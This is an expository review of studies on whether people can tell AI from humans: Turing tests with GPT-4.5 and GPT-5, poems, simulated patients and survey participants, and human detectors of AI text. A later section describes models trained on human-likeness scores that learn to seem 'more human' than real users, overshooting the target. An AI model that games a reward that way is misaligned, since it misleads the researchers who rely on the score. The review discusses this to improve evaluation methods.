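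Jones and Bergen asked their judges only to pick the human. If other judges had to pick the machine, those who had the labels reversed would pick the person, while those who chose the partner they liked better would pick GPT-4.5 again. The judges' written reasons give some support to the first explanation, since many mentioned typing errors or "humanly" language, but others reported only a gut feeling. The wording of the question can also affect people's scores. The human judges had a d′ of 0.27 when they looked for the human answer and 0.77 when they looked for GPT-5's.

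### Longer conversations and newer models

Because five minutes is a short conversation, Jones and Bergen repeated their test with conversations of exactly 15 minutes and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games and Llama won 56% of 151. ELIZA won 17%, compared with 27% among Prolific workers in the shorter games. The extra time may have helped judges catch ELIZA, but they still could not reliably identify the human when the opponent was a language model with a persona.

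The two models rank in opposite orders under the two readings of the test. GPT-4.5's 73% is a better result than GPT-5's 59% if passing means the judge cannot find the human, but GPT-5 came closer to passing, with a d′ of about −0.3, if it means the judge cannot tell human from machine. GPT-5's win rate was only marginally above 50% after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses. The comparison is also rough because the models played against different people for different lengths of time.

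Machines had much lower win rates in other experiments. Rahimov and colleagues cite a three-party test without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In their own five-minute version, both the judge and the hidden human earned a bonus if the judge was right. Judges identified the human in 27 of 29 games against a model with no special prompt, and in 22 of 31 when the model was told to make typing errors, hesitate and tell personal anecdotes. But this model, Llama 3.2 1B, has about one billion parameters, while the Llama in Jones and Bergen's experiment has 405 billion. The results do not show that paid judges would do as well against GPT-4.5.

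Rahimov and colleagues also ran a simple version with a single partner, and stress that accuracy with the human-like prompt rose from 44% with one partner to 71% with two. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the partner in the simple version was always a machine, so someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%.

Voice was still harder to imitate than text early in 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken dialogue systems, people correctly classified 70% of the dialogues between two humans and 84% of those between a human and a machine. They could therefore tell the two kinds of dialogue apart, with a d′ of about 1.5, and usually labelled them correctly.

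### A tie in Finland

Judges should pick an indistinguishable machine as the human about 50% of the time, and a Finnish experiment came very close to that rate. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test in which ChatGPT 5.2 had to pass for a Finn. They expected it to fail because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language.

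Thirty-six people completed the test online, each as the judge in one game and the hidden human in another. The judge asked a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT, picked the one they thought was human, and then asked another question. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers had the model write its own instructions so that their skill at prompting would not affect the result. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human one, so that judges could not use length as a clue.

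In the final verdicts, 17 judges (47%) were right, 16 (44%) were wrong and three (8%) were too uncertain to count either way. The model passed because the result did not differ significantly from chance, which was the criterion the researchers had registered in advance.

So small an experiment excludes very little. Segersven and Henttonen score a right verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an uncertain one as 0, which gives a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

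0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97/√36,

or about −0.30 to 0.36. If the uncertain judges would have split evenly, this corresponds to an accuracy between 35% and 68%, and to a d′ between about −0.5 and +0.7. The result is therefore compatible with judges who are right twice as often as they are wrong, and also with judges who are wrong nearly twice as often as they are right. If the true accuracy were two thirds, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. Researchers would need nearly 400 games to narrow the interval to five percentage points on either side of 50%.

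The judges' reasons help explain the tie. They made 178 choices and explained each one. In 23 cases, the judge said an answer must be human because it used colloquial Finnish. Two of these choices were right, 15 were wrong and six were uncertain. ChatGPT had usually written the more colloquial answer. One judge chose ChatGPT's answer, which had a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna", over a person's advice to their younger self to buy Bitcoin at 18.

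Judges were wrong clearly more often than right across all 58 choices they based on language, but they were right more often than wrong when they looked for memories, feelings and personal tastes, or probed the known limits of language models. These opposite results offset each other to produce the overall tie. Segersven and Henttonen recognise this, writing that judges "were not simply unable to detect human–machine differences". They sorted the reasons by hand and initially disagreed on 39% of them, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the count for colloquial Finnish is too lopsided for sorting errors to explain.

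Each judge made several choices, and the judges' scores also varied somewhat more than guessing would explain, with a standard deviation of 0.53 rather than roughly 0.42. Some judges may have consistently favoured the person and others the machine. Judges may also have stuck with their first pick, since each questioned the same two partners throughout.

### Poems and patients

The same pattern appeared earlier with poems, in Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They took 50 poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, then asked ChatGPT 3.5 for 50 more in the same styles and kept the first ones it produced. Each of 1,634 people read five poems by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and said whether a human or an AI had written each poem.

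Readers were right 46.6% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17 if they favoured neither answer. The effect is small, but over 16,340 answers it is clearly different from guessing. The five poems that readers least often called human were all by human poets, and four of the five they most often called human were by ChatGPT. "Indistinguishable" in the title therefore does not quite fit the result. Porter and Machery themselves conclude that readers used "shared yet flawed heuristics", which means that readers were responding to a difference.

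Agreement between readers about individual poems was barely above zero. Porter and Machery take this as a sign that people were partly guessing, but it could also mean that readers noticed the same features and disagreed about what they meant. The spread of individual readers' accuracy would help to distinguish these explanations, as it did for the crowds.

Porter and Machery think readers took clarity as a sign of human authorship. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, and the AI poems scored higher on all but originality. ChatGPT's poems had obvious subjects and few complicated metaphors. When readers in the first experiment explained their answers, they complained 144 times that a human poem "doesn't make sense", but only 29 times about ChatGPT's poems. Readers seem to have expected to like human poems better, so when they liked a clear poem, they concluded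 that a person had written it.

Once Porter and Machery controlled for readers' ratings of the poems, AI authorship no longer made a poem more likely to pass as human, as their explanation predicts. But this analysis covered only five real poems and five imitations, and most participants rarely read poetry. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, titled his response to the study *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. He and the readers could both be right, since a poem may be easy to like because it is banal.

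Judges give a separate verdict on each poem, as they do on each chat with a single partner, and results for machine items alone are then easy to misread. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players were right in 60% of the games against bots but in 68% of games overall, so they must have done better with human partners. They mistook many bots for people but still judged their partner to be human considerably more often when it was a person.

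In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) report that students' accuracy fell "below chance level" on dialogues in which GPT-4o played a medical patient. Fifty psychology undergraduates each judged ten of these dialogues and ten in which a doctor had played the patient. Without any help, they judged 68% of the GPT-4o dialogues and 78% of the doctor dialogues to be human. Their d′ was therefore about +0.3, and their accuracy on the GPT-4o dialogues was low because they tended to answer "human".

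Half of the students had first read a short hint that computer answers tend to be more formal, somewhat longer, and free of repetition and filler words such as "um". These students called 85% of the human dialogues and 48% of the GPT-4o dialogues human, for a d′ of about 1.1. They had been told both what the features were and that they were typical of the computer, so the experiment cannot show whether the other students had overlooked the formality or had noticed it without knowing that it suggested a computer.

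## What do believability ratings show about simulated people?

The GPT-4o patient is one of many cases in which a language model stands in for a person. Social scientists give a model someone's details, such as age, gender and education, and have it answer a survey or take part in an experiment as that person. Others fill a simulated social network with such characters, or have a model use a search engine as a customer might.

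*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes why researchers might use simulated participants. They are cheap, answer almost at once and can complete long questionnaires without fatigue, and some researchers hope to use them to study groups that are hard to recruit. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) adds reasons specific to social media: large experiments on real users raise ethical problems, some attempts to reduce harm have increased it, and platforms now share less data.

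It is hard to check whether simulated people behave as real ones would. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used language models to simulate interacting groups. It points out that nobody can say what a character should have done without the person it represents, who is often out of reach or imaginary. But anyone can read a conversation and judge whether it sounds plausible. Twelve of the papers relied mainly on such judgements, made by crowdworkers, experts, the papers' own authors or other language models. Fourteen relied mainly on a loose resemblance to known social patterns. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites the same review as finding 22 papers with believability as the main measure, a higher figure that probably combines the two groups.

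### A ranking in a simulated town

In the best-known of these tests, *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a town in the style of a computer game where a language model directed each of the 25 inhabitants. A program stored what each character observed. The model planned the character's day and regularly wrote "reflections", the team's term for conclusions drawn from these records.

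After two simulated days, the team interviewed the characters, asking them, for example, who was running for mayor and what they would do if their breakfast was burning. One hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and could read its records. They then ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. Four sets came from versions of the program, and a crowdworker wrote the fifth. The team converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for comparing video game players.

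| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.9 |
| Program without reflections | 26.9 |
| Program without reflections or plans | 25.6 |
| Crowdworker | 23.0 |
| Program without any records | 21.2 |

The human-written answers came fourth, but this does not mean that the program seemed more human than people do. The team hired one crowdworker for each character to watch the replay, read the records and answer in the character's voice, so nobody was talking about their own life. The first author checked that one answer from each worker was coherent and in character, and had other workers redo four of the 25 sets. Park and colleagues wanted a minimum standard, and say that the crowdworkers did not represent the best that people could do.

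The evaluators also clearly responded differently to the two kinds of answer. If the team used TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that an evaluator would rank the full program above the crowdworker about 88% of the time. The paper also reports a gap of eight standard deviations between the full program and the version without records. This figure exaggerates the difference because the standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more evaluators take part.

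The ranking does answer the question the team asked, which was whether records, plans and reflections each make a character more believable. They did.

### A score of 4.1 with no human logs

In *UXSim*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2025) tested simulated users of a search engine. Developers use such simulators to try out a search system without recruiting people. One version of UXSim chooses queries and clicks by fixed rules. Another has a language model reason about what to do next and write down its "thoughts". Ten graduate students with experience in search system research read ten pairs of session logs. Each pair contained one log from each version, and all the logs were for the same task.

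On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated human-likeness at 4.1 for the language model version and 1.9 for the rule-based version. The gaps for plausibility and coherence were similar. In 92% of comparisons, they said the language model's log came from the more "intelligent and realistic" simulator.

The students did not rate any logs from real people, so their scores show convincingly which of two simulators they found more human-like, but not whether the better one, at 4.1, would pass as human. Real logs might have scored 4.8, which would mean the students noticed something missing from the simulation. If real logs had scored 3.5, the simulation would have been hyperreal, like the StyleGAN2 faces. Even equal scores could have hidden opposite preferences among the students.

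The score of 4.1 may also be partly due to the log shown beside it. Real voices had seemed more human to listeners beside poor imitations, and a rigid, rule-based log could likewise make any log that adapts seem more human. The students liked that the simulated user could "change its mind", which was easy to see because the log included its thoughts, whereas a normal search log records only actions. One of Zerhoudi and Granitzer's data sets contains 296 sessions in which people said what they were thinking before each action. Including a few of those sessions among the ten pairs would have given the score a human benchmark.

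The paper also compares the simulator with real behaviour. The language model version predicted which results people clicked slightly better than the best specialised model, scoring 0.521 against 0.507 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The paper gives no such score for the rule-based version, so we can't tell whether the wide gap in ratings reflects an equally wide gap in statistical fit.

### A classifier in place of the raters

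Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, replaced human raters with a classifier because they consider human judgement subjective, hard to scale and too lenient. Nine open-weight models wrote one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each reply imitating a particular user or group of similar users. The team then trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and machine messages and tested it on unseen messages.

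When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier's accuracy never fell below 85%. The team tried to lower it by adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt, then adding relevant past posts, and then training the models further on real messages. The replies and past posts helped consistently, but the further training made some models easier to detect. Finally, the team had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a second program was most likely to mistake for human. Even then, the classifier was right 70–80% of the time.

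With equal numbers of each kind, an accuracy of 70–80% is a distinguishing advantage of 0.4 to 0.6, or a d′ of roughly 1.0 to 1.7. People do much worse on similar material. Bouleimen and colleagues showed 203 people real Reddit discussions beside simulated ones. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time, a d′ of about 0.4, and 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B had written the simulated one.

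Pagan and colleagues think that people notice whether a text is plausible on the surface but miss deeper differences, especially in how it expresses emotion. They may be right, but the two experiments used different models and different kinds of text. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples, which the people did not have. Some people may have seen a difference without knowing which texts were human. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed comments only from the 58 people who were right at least 80% of the time, so, as with the fish schools, we don't know what the low scorers noticed.

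The set-up may also have made the classifier's task easier, because the models had to write a single sentence, while the human messages were a random sample of people's posts. In a separate analysis, word count was among the most useful clues on Bluesky and Reddit.

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each simulated reply came in meaning to what the user had really written, on a scale where 1 means the same. The changes that made replies harder to detect lowered the median from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, with a smaller drop on X. But in their data on the 20 candidate replies, sounding human and matching the user's meaning seem nearly unrelated. The most human-sounding candidate was also the closest in meaning 5–10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the two are "competing goals", but if the goals competed,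 the same candidate would come first on both less often than chance predicts.

A later experiment supports this reading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write messages that a judge could not tell from a real user's. Its messages also became closer in meaning to the real ones, about as close as those of a model trained specifically to match their meaning.

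Eight of the nine models that Pagan and colleagues tested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the ninth had 70 billion and did no better. Wang and colleagues tested newer and larger models, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It rated GPT-5 and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters as barely more convincing users than a Qwen model with 8 billion. Both large models tended to write long, cautious messages that sounded like an assistant. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise found that simulated posts on X could seem plausible individually but still have detectable language patterns. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

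### From plausible answers to a realistic population

A simulated person could be a poor research subject even if every one of its messages passed as human. Park and colleagues ran into a simple form of this problem while building Smallville, when individually believable actions did not make a believable afternoon. Without a plan for the day, the model had a student called Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

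Rating responses one at a time can also miss a fault that appears only across a population. The characters in Smallville were unusually polite and cooperative. Isabella, who was organising a Valentine's Day party, rarely said no to suggestions, even those that had little to do with her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading. An evaluator who reads one polite acceptance has no reason to object to it, because the fault is how seldom the characters refuse.

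Hullman and colleagues cite several comparisons in which simulated answers varied less than human ones. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues tested how simulated people respond to arguments. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated every participant from a profile that included the person's starting view.

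Five of the six models showed no significant bias towards agreement or disagreement. But GPT-5 Mini's typical answer was wrong by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, even though its errors nearly cancelled out to an average of 0.01. The simulated participants also changed their minds more often than the real ones, though by smaller steps, and most models gave too many neutral answers. No model could predict which comments a person would find convincing. Real participants disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, while each model tended to favour the same ones whichever participant it was simulating.

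If a simulated participant moves from "agree" to "neutral" after reading three comments, a rater will probably find that believable, because real people do it too. But the simulation is wrong about how many people do it. A researcher using the simulation to test whether a new feature reduces polarisation might see views drift towards the middle and wrongly credit the feature.

The models did much worse when they had to guess the starting views from each person's demographics and personality. Pohl and colleagues therefore expect long simulations to become less accurate, because each round starts from views the model produced in the round before. They call this "simulation drift", but their experiment covered only one round, so the drift is a prediction.

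Small errors matter more if they differ between groups. Suppose that supporters of two parties both give an average of $20 to a charity, but a model has one group give $21 and the other $19. The overall average is correct, and every simulated donation may look reasonable, yet the simulation shows a $2 difference between the parties that does not exist. Hullman and colleagues give the general rule. Let Z be a person's group (0 or 1) and ε the simulated answer minus the real one. A regression that uses simulated answers then misstates the difference between the groups by

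Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z).

With two groups, this is the average error in one minus the average error in the other. Simulating more people does not reduce it, but makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

Simulated experiments can also find effects that do not exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The best model reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. At those rates, a significant result from a simulation is almost no evidence that the effect exists. Models may also have been trained on reports of famous experiments, and would then reproduce the results from memory.

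A simulation can even match all the existing data for the wrong reasons. In the early 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling used a simple model to show that neighbourhoods can become segregated merely because residents prefer to have some neighbours like themselves. Discriminatory lending can produce the same pattern. Both explanations fit the present equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if a government outlawed such lending. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* argues that researchers who want to explore situations nobody has observed need a plausible mechanism, and that many of them offer believable characters instead.

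Researchers have several alternatives to ratings. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reruns published experiments with simulated participants, and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated comments with what the same users actually wrote. This comparison matters because *Individual Turing Test* (2026) found that a simulation can seem human to strangers without resembling the person it imitates.

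Hullman and colleagues favour a method that they call statistical calibration, which uses simulated people to supplement real ones. In its simplest form, the researcher estimates an average as

average of all simulated answers + average of (real − simulated) for the people who really took part.

Suppose that 10,000 simulated people average 3.4 on a question. A random sample of 200 real people averages 3.0, and the simulated versions of those 200 average 3.3. The simulated average is 0.3 too high, so the corrected estimate is 3.1. If the 200 represent the population, this method works even when the simulated answers are biased and nobody finds the simulated people believable. However, a poor simulation adds little precision.

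### Training a model to seem human

If human-likeness can be turned into a score, developers can train a model to raise it. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, did this with 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. They had GPT-5 guess which partner in each pair was human and explain why, and boiled its reasons down to 32 traits. They then fitted a formula to the correct answers and kept the 16 traits with the most weight:

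score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b.

Here a is a rating from 1 to 5 of how strongly a trait applies to a conversation, w is the trait's weight, and b is a constant. Short, casual replies had the largest positive weight, followed by typing errors. Slang, emojis and playful humour had negative weights, perhaps because many of the machines in those games were playing a slangy teenager. The formula therefore describes how the people in those games differed from the chatbots they were compared with, and Hasan and colleagues say its weights are not a universal measure.

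Hasan and colleagues trained seven models to prefer the higher-scoring of two conversations with a simulated patient. To test one of them, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, they had 69 people play a doctor who talks to two chatbot patients and decides which seems more human. The trained model earned 61.8% of the available points, the untrained version 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. Although they call these figures win rates, the figures can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 73% against people, because no human played the patient. The improvement was also modest, since the models' final ratings imply that the trained version would beat the untrained one about 55% of the time.

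A score like this does not stop rising when a model matches human behavior. People may write short replies only some of the time, but if short replies raise the score, a model scores best by always writing them. After training, the Qwen model's conversations varied less on several traits, including brevity and how directly the patient answered personal questions. Each patient may have become more convincing while the patients as a group became more alike.

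*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that real people score lower than a simulation that always gives the preferred response, because real people's responses vary. Suppose that 60% of real patients give short answers and 40% give long ones, and that a judge always picks the shorter answer as human, or tosses a coin if both are the same length. A simulated patient that always answers briefly will win 70% of comparisons with randomly chosen real patients, while one with the correct 60–40 mix will win only 50%. A developer who trains for the highest win rate will therefore reject the accurate simulation.

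The paper's solution is to have the judge compare whole sets of human and simulated responses and to retrain the judge whenever the simulation changes.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem and chose a simpler remedy. Their AI judge saw a real message and a simulated one and gave a score s, from 1 if it thought the real message was much more likely to be the user's to 7 if it favoured the simulated one. In early experiments, the model learned to write messages that seemed "more human" than the real ones. The team therefore stopped rewarding scores above 5:

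reward = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6.

A judge who sees no difference should answer 4, so this formula still rewards the model for seeming slightly more human than the user. The results fit that incentive. After this stage of training, people comparing the messages picked the model over the real user 57% of the time in conversations with a chatbot, up from 49%, and 50% of the time on Reddit, up from 41%. Wang and colleagues count both changes as improvements, but only the Reddit change made the model harder to identify. In the chatbot conversations, the rate started close to 50% and moved away from it.

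### When ratings are the right measure

Ratings are still useful, and for some purposes they are the only option, because open-ended text usually has no correct answer to compare it with. A person could reply to a friend's post in many ways, and a program that measures closeness to the actual reply will give a simulation a lower score for producing a different reply that was just as likely. The inhabitants of Smallville had no real counterparts to compare them with.

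Human raters can also notice things that nobody thought to measure, as the students did with the movements of the simulated crowds. Automatic measures of text can miss differences too. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, some of the models that were hardest for the classifier to detect still differed from people in many of the topics and emotions they wrote about.

Ratings are also cheap. Park and colleagues paid 100 evaluators $15 an hour for about half an hour each, about $750 in total, while running the town for two simulated days cost thousands of dollars. A developer could spend a similar amount on ratings to find out whether a simulated customer repeats itself or forgets its own name, before spending more on a careful comparison with data.

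Believability ratings work as a first check if the raters also see real examples. Otherwise, a developer may change something that was already right. Many of the students who watched the crowds mistook real pedestrians' sudden turns for a fault.

Believability ratings are easiest to defend where the audience's impression is the goal. A game character succeeds if players find it believable, whether or not anyone like it exists, and a developer choosing between two versions can ask players which they prefer. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, accept this use for games and other interactive settings, as long as something prevents the characters from stating false facts. They are stricter about research, where they allow simulations as a source of hypotheses if the main patterns still appear with a reworded prompt, a different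 model and a fresh run. For explaining social behaviour, they want the language model to have a limited role within a simulation whose rules researchers can inspect. They see no support at present for using language models alone to make precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

Training exercises fall between games and research. A medical student has to take a simulated patient seriously, and ratings can show whether that happens. But the student also has to be ready for real patients, some of whom are talkative, frightened or rude. Hasan and colleagues gave 5% of their simulated patients a negative trait, such as hostility or arrogance, so that not all of them would be agreeable. Raters can judge whether one of those patients is convincing, but a teacher would have to look at real clinics to find out whether 5% is the right share.

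## Does the answer depend on who judges?

A stranger can compare a simulated person only with people in general, while a friend can compare it with the person it imitates. *Individual Turing Test* collected judgments from both strangers and friends. A volunteer supplied about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build five simulations of the volunteer from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Two searched the messages for relevant ones before answering, one was trained further on the messages, and two did both.

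The test used 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about personal opinions. For each question, judges saw the volunteer's real answer mixed in with the five simulated ones and ranked all six by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years. The other five were strangers who had only a basic profile to go by.

The strangers ranked one simulation, which could search the archive but had no extra training, above the volunteer so consistently that chance would produce such a result only about once in 20 million. The friends, unlike the strangers, ranked the real answers first most often. They gave their lowest rankings to the simulations without extra training, including the one the strangers preferred to the volunteer. A developer who relied on strangers to choose between the versions could have kept one of those that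 friends found least convincing.

Even the friends preferred the real answers to the best simulation by only a modest margin (p = 0.006). The win rates and p-values for the paper's other comparisons imply between 230 and 290 judgements in each. If this comparison had a similar number, the real answer won somewhat less than 60% of the time.

In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, judges who know the person can also ask questions. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, the target and an impersonator pretending to be the target, then decides which is the target. All the human players know each other. The team set topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper and barred personal questions that would give the answer away.

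Ten groups of three friends first played without a machine. The team then had Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the paper's lead author, using his autobiography, a personality test, notes on his writing style and an archive of 434,085 messages. The interrogators in these games were friends who had known him for more than six years on average, and nobody told them an AI might be playing.

| Players | Games | Whom the interrogators chose | 95% confidence interval |
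|---|---|---|---|
| A real target and a friend imitating the target | 30 | the target in 17 (57%) | 39–73% |
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 10 | the AI in 7 (70%) | 40–89% |
| The author and the AI | 20 | the author in 13 (65%) | 43–82% |

None of these results differs significantly from 50%. People could not reliably pick out their own friends in the games without a machine either, so the task was hard. A machine that does well against judges like these has not passed a demanding test, even though the judges know the target. The author also had to play two games at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

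Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish three claims: that the AI imitates the author better than a friend does, that it beats the author himself, and that it is indistinguishable from him. In the ten games between the AI and a friend, neither player was the author, so a win for the AI could show only that it imitated him better than the friend did.

The friends' comments suggest what knowing the author adds. Some thought the AI overused emojis. One noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" too early, since the author often saves the phrase for the end of a conversation. Another expected the author to push back when insulted, but the AI didn't. A stranger might have taken the emojis and slang for signs of a real person, and could not have known when the author tends to use a phrase.

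### What a small panel can support

With 20 games, the interrogators would have had to pick the author at least 15 times for a significant result. If friends can pick him 65% of the time, an experiment of this size would reach that number only about one time in four. Researchers would need about 85 games for an 80% chance of detecting such an ability.

Every game against the AI concerned the same man, so adding interrogators would provide no evidence about other targets. *Individual Turing Test* also studied one person. It gets its very small p-values by treating each ranking as independent, even though each judge ranked many answers from the same sources. These p-values are good evidence about how these 12 judges responded to these answers, but much weaker evidence about friends and strangers in general.

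But a small panel can support a strong claim about its members if each of them judges many items. If one person correctly sorts hundreds of texts into human and machine writing, that proves at least one person can do it.

### Practice with AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, found five people who could tell machine-written articles from human-written ones. The researchers hired nine freelancers to read nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half to the same headlines.

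The first batch contained 60 articles, 30 of them by GPT-4o. Four of the nine readers did not use language models for writing, or at all. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often used language models for writing, and labeled 93% of the AI articles and 3–4% of the human ones as AI, for a d′ above 3.

These five experts then judged four more batches, for a total of 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, an article by OpenAI's o1-pro that most of them thought a human had written. Individually, they were right 91% of the time on average. If five people are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be wrong about roughly two articles in 300, so the vote did about as well as expected.

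Majority voting lowers accuracy when most of the judges have the labels reversed. The undergraduates who watched pairs of crowds were right 27% of the time. A majority of five such judges would be right about 12% of the time.

One expert's failure was also invisible in the vote. This reader recognised 93% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's articles in the fourth. In the fifth batch, o1-pro had instructions to make its writing seem human, and the same reader called 59 of the 60 articles human. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the reader relying too much on informality as a sign of human writing. A cue that works for one model can fail for the next, and the newest model in this experiment dates from 2024.

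Russell and colleagues never told the readers which answers were right. But someone who edits text with a chatbot knows which words came from the chatbot, so the experts had already seen many labelled examples in their work. Their explanations suggest that this experience had corrected some of their beliefs about how human and AI writing differ. The other readers expected people to write more grammatically than AI, while the experts knew that people make more mistakes. The experts had also learned new cues, such as the words "testament" and "crucial", which language models overused at the time.

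Practice may not be the whole explanation, because people who write or edit with AI may have been more careful readers to begin with. Still, the recruitment results support the team's theory. Only one of the first five readers did well, so the team looked for four more people with a background like that reader's, and all four did well too.

Other evidence also suggests that accurate judges are not confined to one small group. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators correctly classified an average of 87.6% of texts across nine languages. Knowing the subject does not guarantee accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of how well people recognise AI content. In one, members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly identified the source of 56% of personal statements, and in another, surgeons did so for 54% of research manuscripts.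 But two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme correctly identified the source of 97% and 99% of statements.

### What feedback changes

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of a Czech text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation. Participants had to pick the human one. A random half of them learned after every answer whether they were right, and the other half got no feedback.

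People without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. The group without feedback did no better at the end than at the start. *TURING* (2026), another study of people judging AI text, likewise found a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%. In the group with feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, which implies an improvement from roughly 53% correct at the start to 75% at the end.

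Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, which did not happen in the group with feedback. People without feedback also made the most mistakes when they were most confident, as many people do with AI faces.

Both groups found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the easier passage was human. Someone who always named the harder passage as human would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the average for people with feedback. People with feedback relied less on the mistaken belief that easy reading suggests a human author. Feedback does not seem to have changed how easy they found the passages, since both groups found the AI passages easier equally often.

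Feedback can therefore raise a score without improving anyone's perception. Suppose that all participants saw the difference well enough to be right 65.1% of the time with the correct labels, but about a third of them had the labels reversed. The average would then be 55.4%, the same as in the group without feedback. If feedback only corrected the reversed labels, the average would rise to 65.1%. The same two averages would result if everyone had the correct labels from the start and feedback raised their d′ from about 0.2 to 0.55.

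A label-free test, in which people pick the odd passage out of three, would separate these explanations if it were given before and after the feedback. People would score about 36% both times if feedback only corrected their labels, but would rise from about 34% to 36% if it improved their perception. Detecting so small a change would take several thousand answers in each group, so researchers would do better to start with a difference that is easier to see.

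Researchers could also collect enough answers to calculate d′ for each person. Someone who goes from −1 to +1 has probably just switched labels, while someone who goes from 0 to +1 has started to use a difference that did not affect their earlier answers. Researchers could also tell some participants only whether their first 20 answers were mostly right or mostly wrong. This could correct reversed labels but would reveal almost nothing about which cues to look for. If these participants improved as much as those given full feedback, correcting the labels would probably explain most of the benefit.

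Some training tries to correct labels directly. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes a course that draws attention to six qualities of a face, including symmetry, proportions and attractiveness. Everyone who took it improved, and the best came close to a perfect score. Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, says AI faces have more of these three qualities but untrained people often take them as signs of a human. The earlier study by Miller and colleagues supports the second claim only for proportions, because its participants already took symmetry and attractiveness as signs of AI. The course may therefore have corrected some beliefs and strengthened others that were already right.

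### What an average near 50% can hide

Most people in these studies have had little practice or feedback, and on average they do only slightly better than guessing. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants in total. People were right 56.1% of the time, and 62.2% of the time in experiments that tried to improve detection.

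An earlier analysis, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), covered sound, pictures, text and video. People were correct 55.5% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), and 52% of the time for text alone. With help such as feedback or AI support, average accuracy rose to 65.1%.

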